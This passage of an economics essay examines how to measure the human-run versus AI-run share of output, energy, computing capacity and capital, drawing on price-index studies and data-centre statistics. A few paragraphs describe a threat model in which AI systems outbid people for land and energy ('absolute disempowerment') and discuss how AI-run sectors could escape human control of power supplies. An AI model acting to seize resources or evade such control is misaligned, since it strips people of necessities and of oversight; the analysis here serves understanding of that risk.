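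Services are cheap in poor countries, so spending understates how much of them people there consume. At national prices, the service share of GDP rose by 1.2 percentage points for each additional $1,000 of GDP per person. At international prices it fell by 0.3 points, which is close to no relationship. Services took 22.9% of spending in Sri Lanka and 48.7% in the United States, but at international prices the shares were 40.7% and 40.8%, a closer match than for most pairs of countries.

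Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, explain how a sector's real share can hold steady while its nominal share rises. Suppose productivity grows faster in manufacturing than in services by g percent a year, and workers can move freely between sectors. In their model, the quantity of manufactures relative to services then grows by σ × g percent a year, while spending on services relative to manufactures grows by (1 − σ) × g percent. If g is 2 and σ is 0.1, the quantity ratio rises by about 10% over fifty years, and the spending ratio more than doubles. Workers move into services as spending does, so the output of services nearly keeps pace with that of manufacturing despite slower productivity growth.

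Other studies disagree about whether the real share was steady. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2008) found that American industries with stagnant technology had rising relative prices and falling relative real output from 1948 to 2001. *Must the growth rate decline*, a Bank of England paper, cites evidence that services' share of constant-price output has been rising steadily in advanced economies.

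Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. "Services" includes both live theatre and telecommunications, one of the most technically progressive industries. Nordhaus sorts industries by their productivity growth, which makes the result more relevant to a human-run sector whose output per person barely rises. Figures from Duernecker and colleagues are consistent with that result. Since about 1980, the price of education, health and housing has risen strongly relative to other services, while relative spending on them has stayed roughly constant, so their relative quantity must have fallen.

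The measured trend in a sector's share of real output can also depend on the choice of price index. Heston and Summers had usable price indexes from four countries when they tried to measure the trend in the service share between 1970 and 1980. The share rose or fell depending on which country's index they used.

Even if the real share of services held steady in the past, that is little reason to expect the same of a human-run sector. Services kept pace with manufacturing by absorbing workers from farms and factories. People who lose jobs to AI could enlarge schools and care in the same way, but only until there are no more workers to move. If the human-run sector started with a fifth of all workers and ended with all of them, its output could grow fivefold without any rise in productivity, which is far short of a hundredfold. After that, the human-run share at fixed prices will fall as long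 as machine production grows faster than population and productivity per person combined.

### Courts, schools and offices

All of these calculations require a count of the human-run sector's output, but nobody counts much of what governments provide. National accountants value a criminal trial at what it costs, and often estimate its real output from the same costs.

A hypothetical court has 100 staff, who decide 10,000 cases a year. Ten years later, with better case files, the same 100 people decide 15,000, and their pay has doubled. Spending on the court has also doubled. If the statistician's deflator for court services is an index of court salaries, it has doubled too, so measured real output is unchanged. The extra 5,000 cases are not counted, and the whole pay increase is treated as a rise in the price of court services. Measured productivity growth is zero by construction, and measured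 output would be the same if the court had decided only 5,000 cases.

The method therefore builds part of the Baumol effect into the data. A public service whose output is measured by its staff will always seem stagnant next to an industry whose products are counted, and its real share will fall even if it is improving quickly. If the human-run sector in the two-sector example consisted of courts and public schools, such accounts would show its output as a flat 50 units, whatever they achieved.

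Researchers work around this problem in different ways. Duernecker and colleagues leave public administration and defence out of their study because their value added is hard to measure. Heston and Summers kept government in, and compared it across countries using salaries for 25 government occupations. They assumed that government workers such as secretaries and truck drivers are less productive in poor countries, where offices have less equipment. They therefore reduced estimated productivity by 30% in countries with less than 30% of US GDP per person, and by 15% in those between 30% and 50%. These reductions are defensible guesses, but changing them would change the estimated quantity of government output in half the world.

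Counting results is better in principle, and Heston and Summers prefer counting the children who complete a grade to counting teachers. But a count of results can miss differences in quality. A rural doctor in India might see a patient every two to five minutes and greatly improve their health, while a doctor in a rich country sees far fewer patients and examines each more thoroughly. Counting patients would credit the Indian doctor with much more output, while counting doctors would treat the two as equal. The problem is worse for courts, because a judge who decides twice as many cases may be deciding them carelessly.

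In an economy like the two-sector example, such errors would affect measured growth far more than the real share. Suppose the human-run sector actually doubled its output, from 50 units to 100, while the AI-run sector still grew from 50 to 5,000. At year-0 prices, the human-run share would be 2% instead of 1%. But a correct chained index would show the economy growing 3.9-fold instead of 1.98-fold, because nearly all spending goes to the sector that doubled. Accounts that measured courts and schools by their staff would miss most of that difference.

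## Why the output of AI is hard to count

The output of courts and schools is hard to count because nobody sells it by the unit. AI companies do charge by the unit, using tokens, which are pieces of text about three quarters of a word long. But SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* points out that a million tokens can be junk, a legal document or a decision that changes a company's strategy. A token count is therefore a poor measure of how much AI produces, and any better measure has to compare the quality of this year's tokens with last year's.

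### From electricity to spending

Korinek and McKelvey could not simply add up sales, because official statistics scatter AI across cloud computing, software publishing and professional services, and companies give away some of their AI or use it themselves. Instead, they start with the electricity used by US data centres and convert it into hours of work by each type of chip, using data on the power each type draws and the mix of chips in use. They then multiply those hours by the rental price of that type of chip to estimate spending.

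Suppose a data centre has enough electricity to run 1,000 identical chips all year, which is 8.76 million chip-hours. If such chips rent for $2 an hour, the method records $17.5 million of spending, even if the owner never rented out a chip.

| | Spending on AI computing | Capacity, in H100-equivalent chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $37 billion | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | $90 billion | 3.4 million |
| 2025 | $219 billion | 10.7 million |

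The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip. Capacity grew faster than spending because newer chips do more work per dollar. As a check, Korinek and McKelvey made a second estimate from chip sales, and it roughly matched the first once they allowed for its global coverage.

The paper then has to divide the computing between training, which produces new models, and inference, which runs finished models to answer requests. Companies publish very little about the split, so the paper assumes half each. This matters because the two halves get very different price adjustments.

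### The price of a fixed level of performance

For inference, the deflator tracks the price of the same performance from month to month. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) collected the prices for *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. For each tier of benchmark scores, their data give the price per token of the cheapest model available. Korinek and McKelvey chained the monthly changes in these prices into a single index. A new top tier enters the index only in the month after it appears, so its arrival doesn't count as a price change.

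On this index, the price of a token fell 35-fold, or 97%, a year. Newer models also write longer answers to the same questions, with length growing about 2.2-fold a year, so the price of an answer fell 16-fold, or 94%, a year. Inference spending grew 2.4-fold a year over the same period, so real inference output grew about 39-fold a year.

Training has no market price of this kind, so the paper uses an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls by about two thirds a year. Together with the growth in chips, this makes real training output grow about ninefold a year. The estimate, which comes from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, is imprecise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives its 95% interval as a halving of the computing needed every 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is a 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold gain in efficiency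 each year. The data also end before the two years of growth that the paper measures.

### The island's accounts

To turn these figures into AI GDP, Korinek and McKelvey draw up accounts for their imaginary island and subtract its imports. Training counts as investment in "model capital" and stays on the island. Chips and buildings come from the human economy, so they add equally to investment and imports and cancel out.

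| Billions of dollars, current prices | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 18.5 | 109.6 |
| AI services sold | 27.7 | 164.4 |
| Less electricity | −2.3 | −11.9 |
| Less human labour | −1.9 | −11.3 |
| AI GDP | 41.9 | 250.7 |

Several figures in this estimate come from rules of thumb. Services revenue is inference spending times 1.5, a markup based on AI companies' reported margins, and nearly all of the labour figure is provisionally set at 10% of inference spending. No plausible change to these rules would alter the order of magnitude of AI GDP. In 2025 it was under 1% of US GDP, about as much as the revenue of US scheduled airlines.

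The choice of prices changes it far more. The chained index of real AI GDP rose 744-fold in two years. Applying that growth forwards from 2023, or backwards from 2025, gives

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Current prices | $42 billion | $251 billion |
| 2023 prices | $42 billion | $31 trillion |
| 2025 prices | $0.34 billion | $251 billion |

The $31 trillion is roughly the size of the whole US economy. Adding it to everything else the country produced would make AI about half of all output, compared with under 1% at 2025 prices. The share of information-processing equipment in US investment also depended on which year's prices were used, but that difference took decades to develop.

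Neither figure can serve as the sector's real share. At 2023 prices, Americans would have needed their entire national income to buy the AI output of 2025, so they would have bought almost none of it. In 2023, customers paid $42 billion for the best AI available, which would be worth a third of a billion at 2025 prices. The $31 trillion is also in chained dollars, so it cannot be added to the output of other sectors to get a total for the economy.

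### Testing the deflator

A 16-fold fall in price means that $100 of inference buys 16 times as many answers of a given quality, but those answers are not necessarily worth 16 times as much. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) objects that such adjustments describe what producers supply, while extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users beyond some point. Economy-wide evidence gives this objection some support. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports that in mid-2026 most US firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on aggregate productivity appeared small.

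Buyers do seem to want better models, though. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of 2023's state-of-the-art performance fell about a thousandfold, yet the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly flat. Customers as a group kept paying for better models, but this varied by task. Programmers used models close to the best available, while people mostly used much weaker ones for translation and role-play.

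A more specific weakness is that the index uses the cheapest model in each tier. Open models, which anyone with the hardware can run, cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, but they accounted for less than 30% of tokens. Buyers evidently saw differences that the benchmarks didn't measure. If the cheapest model in a tier is a closed one at $10 and an open one arrives at $1, the index records a 90% price cut, even if most customers keep paying $10. The 94% figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

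Other ways of measuring the price give smaller falls. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running an entire benchmark, which accounts directly for longer answers. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest top models on these tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because those models were bigger and reasoned at greater length.

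In *Is Software Eating the World?*, a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) instead tracked the launch prices of leading models from March 2023 to March 2026. The price per token fell by 24.5% a year, or by 38.5% a year when they divided each price by the model's score on an index of general capability. Statisticians usually adjust computer prices by valuing separate features such as speed and memory, but Bontadini and colleagues think this method suits AI badly because progress comes in jumps and from all parts of the system at once.

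Their alternative divides by a capability index on which one model from June 2024 has about 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, so it treats GPT-5 as 15% more capable. Nothing about the scale justifies that ratio. The estimate is also based on 19 model launches and has a 95% interval of 14% to 56% a year.

Applying each rate to AI services alone shows the consequences most clearly. Sales of these services were $28 billion in 2023 and $164 billion in 2025.

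| Source of the price index | Yearly fall in price | AI services of 2025 at 2023 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey | 94% | $42 trillion |
| Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure | 90% | $16 trillion |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure | 80% | $4 trillion |
| Bontadini and colleagues, adjusted for capability | 38.5% | $0.4 trillion |

The first row is larger than the $31 trillion for the whole island, another case of chained totals not matching their parts. Real output differs by a factor of about a hundred between the first and last rows, although the spending is identical. The rates differ because they describe different customers. The price has collapsed for someone with one fixed task, such as sorting emails, while someone who always needs the best model has seen a much smaller fall per token and may be paying more per task. No single index fits the whole market, because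 it includes both kinds of customer and many move from one model to the next. For fixed tasks, the fivefold to tenfold range is the best supported, because it is based on the prices of complete tests and doesn't need a separate correction for length.

Official price indexes err in the other direction. Carollo and colleagues report that measured software prices have recently risen, perhaps partly because sellers have added AI features and charged for them. A statistician who divides spending by a rising price index will find that real output grew more slowly than spending.

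### Free, internal and intermediate output

Free chatbots and AI that a company runs for its own purposes add nothing to the company's sales figures. Korinek and McKelvey count both, because the chips that run them use electricity like any others. But they value this output only at the cost of the computing plus a markup. If a free answer saves someone a $200 consultation, the estimate includes only a few cents for it.

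SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies the chip and AI industries, uses "dark output" for AI work that official statistics miss or distort. For example, the price of a simple will had fallen from $400 to $150 over thirty years, and an AI system can now draft one for 50 cents. Statisticians have no unit of legal service to count, so they estimate output by dividing lawyers' receipts by surveyed prices. When people stop paying lawyers for simple wills, receipts fall. If the average price of the remaining, harder work also rises, the accounts show a legal sector that is shrinking and getting more expensive, even though as many people as before have wills.

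Another example is less convincing. A firm replaces a $10,000 personnel service with internal work using $10 of tokens, and SemiAnalysis concludes that GDP falls by $9,990. That would be right if the buyer were a household, whose purchases are part of final output, but a firm's purchases are inputs. The personnel company loses $10,000 of value added, but if the buyer's own sales do not change, the buyer's value added rises by $9,990. Nearly all the money stays in GDP, moving from the personnel company's wages and profits to the buyer's profits. If the buyer passes the saving on to its customers, nominal GDP falls, but with a good price index for the final product, real GDP would not change.

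The essay's other category is work that nobody did before because it cost too much. When the price of a literature review drops from $2,000 to $2, people order one before every project. The accounts record only $2 for each review, however useful it is. SemiAnalysis also estimates that employers pay about $1.5 trillion for tasks that current AI could take over or assist with, but it presents this figure as labour exposed to AI, which is different from missing output.

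Most AI output is an input to something else, which limits how much growth the official figures can have missed. A better model adds to real GDP only if it leads to more or better final products. For an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey assume that every quality gain passed straight through to final output, which would have raised real US GDP growth by 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. An annual index of the type BEA uses gives about those numbers when applied to their spending and output data. An index with continuously updated weights gives roughly 0.7 and 1.5 points, so even this bound depends on the statistical method. The true figure is probably far lower, and Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that today's errors materially affect headline GDP.

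They expect the errors to grow. Semiconductors improved for decades, but their prices fell almost as fast, and they remained a small part of GDP. Earlier researchers looked for large amounts of uncounted output from the computer and internet era and found only modest amounts. In both cases, the gains depended on human time and attention. A faster chip made a worker more productive, but the firm still needed the worker. AI might replace the worker. Its sellers would then compete with human wages as well as last year's models, so prices might stop falling. If they did, growth in AI output would show up directly in spending.

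Past data fit the first half of this argument. Bontadini and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.54 between capital and labour, using data from nine industries in twelve countries between 1998 and 2019. When σ is below 1, machines take a smaller share of income as they get cheaper. Any claim that AI will push σ above 1 is a forecast, and those years contain almost no evidence on it.

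### New goods and slow growth

Even perfect price indexes would not make GDP growth a reliable sign of how much machines produce. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, shows this with an economy of two goods, where each person's satisfaction is

u = ln(x₁) + x₂

At first only good 1 exists, and its output grows by 2% a year. When output reaches one unit per person, a technological advance automates production and makes good 2 possible at the same cost per unit. Another unit of good 1 is now worth less than 1, while another unit of good 2 is always worth 1, so people put all additional capacity into good 2. Productivity grows by 30% a year for 14 years, after which each person has one unit of good 1 and about 66 of good 2.

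Then productivity in good 1 starts to grow by 100% a year, and productivity in good 2 stops growing. Each time the quantity of good 1 doubles, its price relative to good 2 halves, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. A chained index weights each good's growth by its share of spending, so measured GDP grows by 100%/67, or about 1.5%, a year. Without good 2, measured growth would have been 100%, so inventing it cut measured growth by a factor of 67 even though it made everyone better off.

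This differs from the usual complaint that statisticians add new products too late and miss their early benefits, as happened with US telephone prices when mobile phones arrived. In Trammell's example, good 2 enters at a price at which people want none of it, so the index misses no benefits. In the comments on the essay, Jess Riedel argues that this is the Baumol effect again, because the result would be the same if good 2 had always been available but people hadn't wanted it until they had enough of good 1. The arithmetic seems right, but in Baumol's examples the output of one good grows slowly because people make it, whereas machines could make both of Trammell's goods. Growth of 1.5% is therefore possible whether the human-run sector receives nearly all spending or none of it.

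Growth forecasts are therefore a poor guide to how much of production people will still run. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they still think growth of 4–5% a year is more reasonable to expect over the next 10 to 15 years than anything above 10%.

### Which way the errors run

Some of these faults distort shares of spending, and others only shares of real output.

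| Fault | Human-run share of spending | Human-run share of real output |
|---|---|---|
| Free AI services have no price | Too large | Too large |
| Official price indexes miss the fall in AI prices | No effect | Too large |
| Benchmark-based indexes overstate how useful AI has become | No effect | Too small |
| Legal price surveys mistake a harder mix of cases for inflation | No effect | Too small |
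| GDP leaves out unpaid housework and care | Too small | Too small |

Two human-run clinics with the same staff and AI software can add different amounts to the human-run sector, depending on whether they own the software or rent it. If a clinic owns the system that writes its reports, the value of those reports is part of the clinic's value added, so machine work counts toward the human-run sector. If the clinic rents the same system through the cloud, the fee counts as a purchased input and is assigned to the supplier. Bontadini and colleagues regard many such fees as rent for capital that the user never owns. Counting them as inputs makes the industries that use AI look smaller and the industry that supplies it look larger, with little effect on the total.

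Unpaid work is currently by far the largest omission from measures of spending. SemiAnalysis cites an estimate by Britain's statistics office that household production is worth 63% of GDP. If the human-run sector made up half of a market economy and people also did unpaid work worth 63% of GDP, counting that work would raise the sector's share of the combined total to 69%.

The choice of price index affects measured real output more than anything else. Of the two kinds available, official software prices make the human-run sector look too large, while the 94% deflator probably makes it look too small. The first error is likely to become more serious, because the amount of AI work missing from the accounts can grow as fast as the number of chips and the quality of the models allow, whereas the missing hours of unpaid care or legal work are limited.

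## Share of energy, computing capacity and materials

A kilowatt-hour was the same amount of energy in 2023 as in 2025, so measuring sectors by their energy use requires no price index. The same is true of hectares of land and tonnes of copper. Physical measures therefore avoid the problem that made the AI output of 2025 worth either $251 billion or $31 trillion.

Shares of energy, computing capacity and materials also measure things that sectors have to compete for. A clinic and a bank can both run copies of the same AI-written program, but gas burned by one is no longer available to the other. If an AI-run sector takes more of a fixed supply of energy or land, less remains for everyone else.

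### Outbidding people for land and power

Kulveit and colleagues describe how this competition could leave people in a rich economy struggling to meet even basic needs, an outcome they call absolute disempowerment. AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities might become unaffordable while total output kept growing. Virtual entertainment might still be abundant. Markets might also stop maintaining supply chains that only human customers need.

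The outcome of the bidding depends on what each buyer can earn from the resource. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that electricity made up about 5% of US spending on AI computing in 2025. If its price doubled, computing would cost about 5% more. A greenhouse that spends 30% of its budget on heat and light would cost 30% more to run, and might have to close. Ostrovsky (2026) similarly argues in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that data centre operators who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

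Whether people would go short also depends on supply. Higher electricity prices encourage companies to build power stations, and Ostrovsky expects US generation to keep up with demand. Land is a harder case because its quantity is nearly fixed. But a family that owns farmland gets richer when bidders push up its price, so the danger is mainly to people who have to buy what they need and whose incomes don't keep pace with prices.

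### Energy in the two-sector example

If a unit of output requires one unit of energy in either sector, the later year's 50 human-run units use 1% of the energy and the 5,000 AI-run units use the rest. The other rows show what happens if the AI-run sector becomes ten times as efficient.

| | Energy used by human-run sector | Energy used by AI-run sector | Human-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal efficiency | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |
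| AI-run sector ten times as efficient | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| Ten times as efficient, with ten times the output | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |

The human-run sector's share of energy use rises ninefold between the first two rows, although both sectors produce the same amount as before and people use no more energy. In the third row, the AI-run sector uses all the energy it saved to produce more, and the human-run share returns to 1%.

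Actual AI use has gone even further than the third row. The International Energy Agency reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, the number of tasks would have grown at least 15-fold. But part of the extra electricity went to tasks that need more energy, since making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much as a simple text answer.

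The share also doesn't measure whether people have enough energy. In every row of the table, the human-run sector has the 50 units it needs. If the economy still had only the 100 units of energy it used in year 0, and AI-run firms bought 91 of them, the human-run share would again be 9%. But the remaining nine units would support only nine units of human-run output. One would have to know the total supply and the price of energy to tell these cases apart.

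### Electricity used by data centres

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity worldwide in 2025. That was 1.7% of world consumption, which was 28,600 TWh according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).

Their share is larger in the United States. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated how many servers of each type were running, multiplied each number by the power that type draws, and added cooling and other overheads.

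| | Latest estimate | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| World (IEA) | 485 TWh, 1.7% of electricity (2025) | 950 TWh, about 3% |
| United States (Smith and colleagues) | 192 TWh, 4.7% of electricity (2024) | 649 TWh, 11.8% |

On the US projection, data centres would account for a third of all growth in electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. The IEA's newest world projection, in its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, is slightly higher than the one in the table, with data centres using about 1,000 TWh in 2030, as reported by Kitson (2026) in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) says this figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on policies governments have adopted or announced.

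Physical figures are uncertain too. Smith and colleagues give a range of 9.5% to 15.3% for 2030, and *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, gives 9% to 17%. Smith and colleagues' main projection rises by a fifth if servers answering users' requests are assumed to be busier and to draw more power when idle. Estimates of past use also differ. Canary Media cites nearly 313 TWh for US data centres in 2025, while steady growth along Smith and colleagues' path would give about 240 TWh. Still, the top of their range for 2030 is only 1.6 times the bottom, whereas the price indexes for AI services produced estimates of real output that differed by a factor of about a hundred.

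The share depends more on what counts as the total. Electricity is only part of the energy people use. The IEA equates 13 exajoules with 3% of the world's final energy consumption, which implies a total of about 430 exajoules. Data centres' 485 TWh of electricity is 1.7 exajoules, or 0.4% of that total.

Data centres also do much besides AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts if they ran at full power, close to the peak demand of New York State. Over a year they would use about 263 TWh, or 0.9% of world electricity. Actual use is lower because chips are often partly idle.

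Data-centre electricity is a reasonable measure of how much energy AI computing takes, but a poor proxy for how energy is divided between the human-run and AI-run sectors. People still run nearly all the companies that use AI, so none of this electricity yet counts as the energy use of an AI-run sector. A future AI-run sector would also use a lot of energy outside data centres, in the mines, factories and vehicles that AI systems operated.

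### Computing capacity

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's maximum number of 8-bit operations per second with that of an Nvidia H100. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. Epoch AI also reports that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

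Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of this capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The companies that own the chips are often not the ones using them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity the leading AI developers use, whoever owns the chips.

| End of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Owned by the company | Used by its AI lab |
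|---|---|---|
| Google (Google DeepMind) | About 5 million | 1.6 million |
| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | 2.3 million | 1.0 million |
| OpenAI | Very little | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.2 million |

Google rents many of its chips to other companies, and Meta needs many of its own to choose the posts and advertisements its users see. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing capacity they use, so a ranking by ownership would leave out two of the three largest users in the table.

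Measuring computing capacity in H100-equivalents also brings back the problem of comparing quality. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Suppose two countries each own a million H100-equivalents, but one country's chips are newer and run agents twice as fast for the same rating. That country has half of the combined capacity by rating, but two thirds if capacity is measured by the work agents can do.

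A human-run sector's share of computing capacity could fall almost to zero while its people worked as much as ever, because judges, nurses and musicians do most of their thinking without chips. The measure is much more useful for comparing AI companies or countries with one another than for comparing people with machines.

### Compared with the share of spending

AI accounts for a larger share of electricity use than of spending in the US. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment doubled as a share of GDP during the AI boom.

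| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| AI GDP at current prices, 2025 | Under 1% of US GDP |
| Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking, early 2026 | 1.4% of US GDP |
| Electricity used by all data centres, 2024 | 4.7% of US electricity |
| AI GDP at 2023 prices, 2025 | About half of US output |

The rows measure different activities, since investment includes buildings not yet in operation and the electricity figure includes ordinary web services. But AI's share of electricity is plausibly larger than its share of spending, because running AI takes more electricity per dollar of value added than most American work does.

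An activity can also use a large share of energy without giving anyone much power. Air conditioning uses 12% of US electricity and lighting 8%, according to Ostrovsky, while AI uses only a few percent. Few people would conclude that air conditioner makers have more influence over the government than AI companies do.

### Adding up joules, hectares and chips

Physical measures avoid a price index only as long as each resource is totaled separately. Suppose the human-run sector uses 90% of the land, 10% of the energy and 1% of the chips. The simple average is 34%. If farmland and building land are counted as separate resources, and the sector uses 90% of each, the average rises to 48%. Weighting each resource by its cost would avoid such arbitrary choices, but the shares would again depend on which year's prices one chose.

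A steelworks uses energy to change a material, while a data centre uses it to calculate, so comparing their energy use does not show the relative value of what they make. Within a data centre, less than half of the power reaches the AI chips, and much of the rest goes to cooling. For its 30-gigawatt estimate, Epoch AI assumes that a building needs 2.5 times the power of its chips. If better cooling reduced this to 2, the same chips would need 24 gigawatts to do the same work. Tonnes are an even worse measure, because a tonne of gravel would count the same as a tonne of memory chips.

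The materials that AI companies compete hardest for barely appear in totals like these. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. A town that needs a new gas-fired power station may have to wait longer for a turbine, even if data centres use only a small share of the town's electricity.

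### Local shortages

Data centres' share of electricity use is much larger in some states than nationally. They used 26% of Virginia's electricity in 2023, according to the Atlantic Council's *To win the AI race the US needs an all-of-the-above energy strategy* (2025). By 2030 their share could exceed 20% in seven other states, including Arizona, Indiana and Oregon, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

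A high local share doesn't always mean a shortage. Electricity prices in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa often rose less between 2020 and 2025 than they did nationally. When a grid has spare capacity, a large new customer helps to pay for existing power stations and lines, which can lower the price for everyone. A grid without spare capacity needs new power stations and lines to serve that customer, and someone has to pay for them.

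AI may have begun to bid up the price of electricity, which people also need, but the evidence is much weaker than the growth in electricity use might suggest. Wholesale electricity prices in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers instead blame the grid operator's faulty forecasts, noting that prices rose much less in Texas, where data centres are also expanding.

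Clean air is a local resource too. In Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines to power its Colossus 1 data centre, reportedly without pollution controls. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, then rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods. The site used a tiny share of US electricity, but nearby residents had no substitute for the local air.

Physical shares are useful for assessing the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe when each share covers one resource in one place and is reported with the resource's price and the amount that people still get. A falling human share is a direct warning if the supply is fixed, but may be harmless if the supply is growing.

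### Using energy and controlling it

Resource control is the power to decide how energy, computing capacity, land and other resources are used. A person or company can control resources that someone else consumes.

The staff of a human-run electricity grid use very little power in their own offices, but they can disconnect an AI-run data centre that gets all its electricity from the grid. If the whole AI-run sector in the example depended on such grids, the human-run sector would use 1% of the energy and be able to withhold the other 99%. If a third of the AI-run sector's energy came from its own generators, people could still withhold about two thirds of the total.

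Some data centres already accept a limited version of this arrangement. The IEA recommends "non-firm" grid connections, under which a data centre gets connected sooner if it agrees to use less power when the grid is short. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that US grids could free up 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak demand. That is about 22 hours of normal use a year, so the right to interrupt supply for a few hours can matter far more than the share of annual energy involved suggests.

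Data centres can also pay to avoid the grid operator's control by generating their own power. A study by the research firm Cleanview, cited by E&E News, found that a third of planned US data centres would have power supplies "behind the meter", meaning on their own side of the grid connection. The IEA calculates that a reliable gas-powered site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. Electricity is about 5% of the cost of AI computing, so even a 70% rise in the electricity bill would add less than 4% to that cost. Most developers still prefer the grid. A site with its own turbines needs gas, spare parts and permission to operate, so people who run pipelines or issue permits might gain the control that the grid operator lost.

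Control over computing capacity is divided as well. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns Colossus 1, but Anthropic has agreed to rent all of it. Anthropic chooses what the chips compute, while SpaceXAI keeps whatever rights the contract leaves it. When Microsoft's cloud customers use OpenAI's models, OpenAI receives some of the revenue but doesn't operate the chips. Counting each chip once, under either its owner or its user, would leave out others who share control of it.

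Being able to stop a use of resources is also different from being able to direct it. The grid operator can shut down the data centre but can't choose which programs it runs. Threatening a shutdown helps the operator bargain only if it can bear the consequences, which might include losing the AI systems that keep the grid stable or a court ordering it to restore the supply.

Energy use is a good guide to decision power when the user also controls the supply, as an AI-run mine would if it owned its gas field and no outsider could shut it down. Otherwise, energy use can overstate or understate the user's power. For example, people might use 90% of a city's electricity in their homes while an AI-run utility decides which districts lose power during a shortage.

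## Share of investment and ownership

Building its own gas turbines requires a data centre to spend some money now and means it won't depend on the grid operator for decades. Such spending barely affects this year's output, but it changes who will control which resources later.

Investment is spending on things that help produce output in later years, such as factories, machines, software and trained AI models. These make up an economy's capital. If a sector produces 1% of output but receives 30% of investment, its share of output will probably rise.

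### How a small owner overtakes a large one

Suppose two groups own all the capital in an economy. The old owners have 90 units, which grow by 5% a year, and the new owners have 10 units, which grow by 15% a year. Both rates compound continuously, meaning that each bit of growth starts to grow as soon as it appears. The two groups are level when

90 × e^(0.05t) = 10 × e^(0.15t), so t = ln(9) / 0.10 ≈ 22 years

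| Year | Old owners' capital | New owners' capital | New owners' share of capital | New owners' share of net investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 25% |
| 11 | 156 | 52 | 25% | 50% |
| 22 | 270 | 270 | 50% | 75% |
| 44 | 810 | 7,290 | 90% | 96% |

Net investment is what each group adds to its capital in a year, after replacing what has worn out. At the start, the old owners add 4.5 units a year and the new owners add 1.5.

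The old owners' capital triples by year 22 and reaches nine times its original size by year 44. Statistics on their wealth would show steady progress, even though by year 44 they own only a tenth of the total. The new owners' share of investment reaches half after 11 years, when they still own only a quarter of the capital, so investment is a useful early sign of where an economy is heading.

How long the new owners would take to catch up depends on the gap between the two growth rates. They would need 110 years if the gap were 2 percentage points instead of 10, and about seven years if it were 30.

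The gap doesn't require the new owners to have better machines. In the Forethought essay, Trammell describes an economy in which robots can build more robots without any human help. The number of robots then grows at a rate of

s × A − δ

where A is the number of robots that one robot could build in a year if it did nothing else, s is the fraction of its time it spends building them, and δ is the fraction of robots that wear out each year. Let A be 0.5 and δ be 0.1. If the old owners have their robots spend 30% of their time building robots and the rest producing things for the owners to enjoy, their capital grows by 5% a year. If the new owners choose 50%, theirs grows by 15%. The robots are identical, and the old owners fall behind only because they consume more of what they have.

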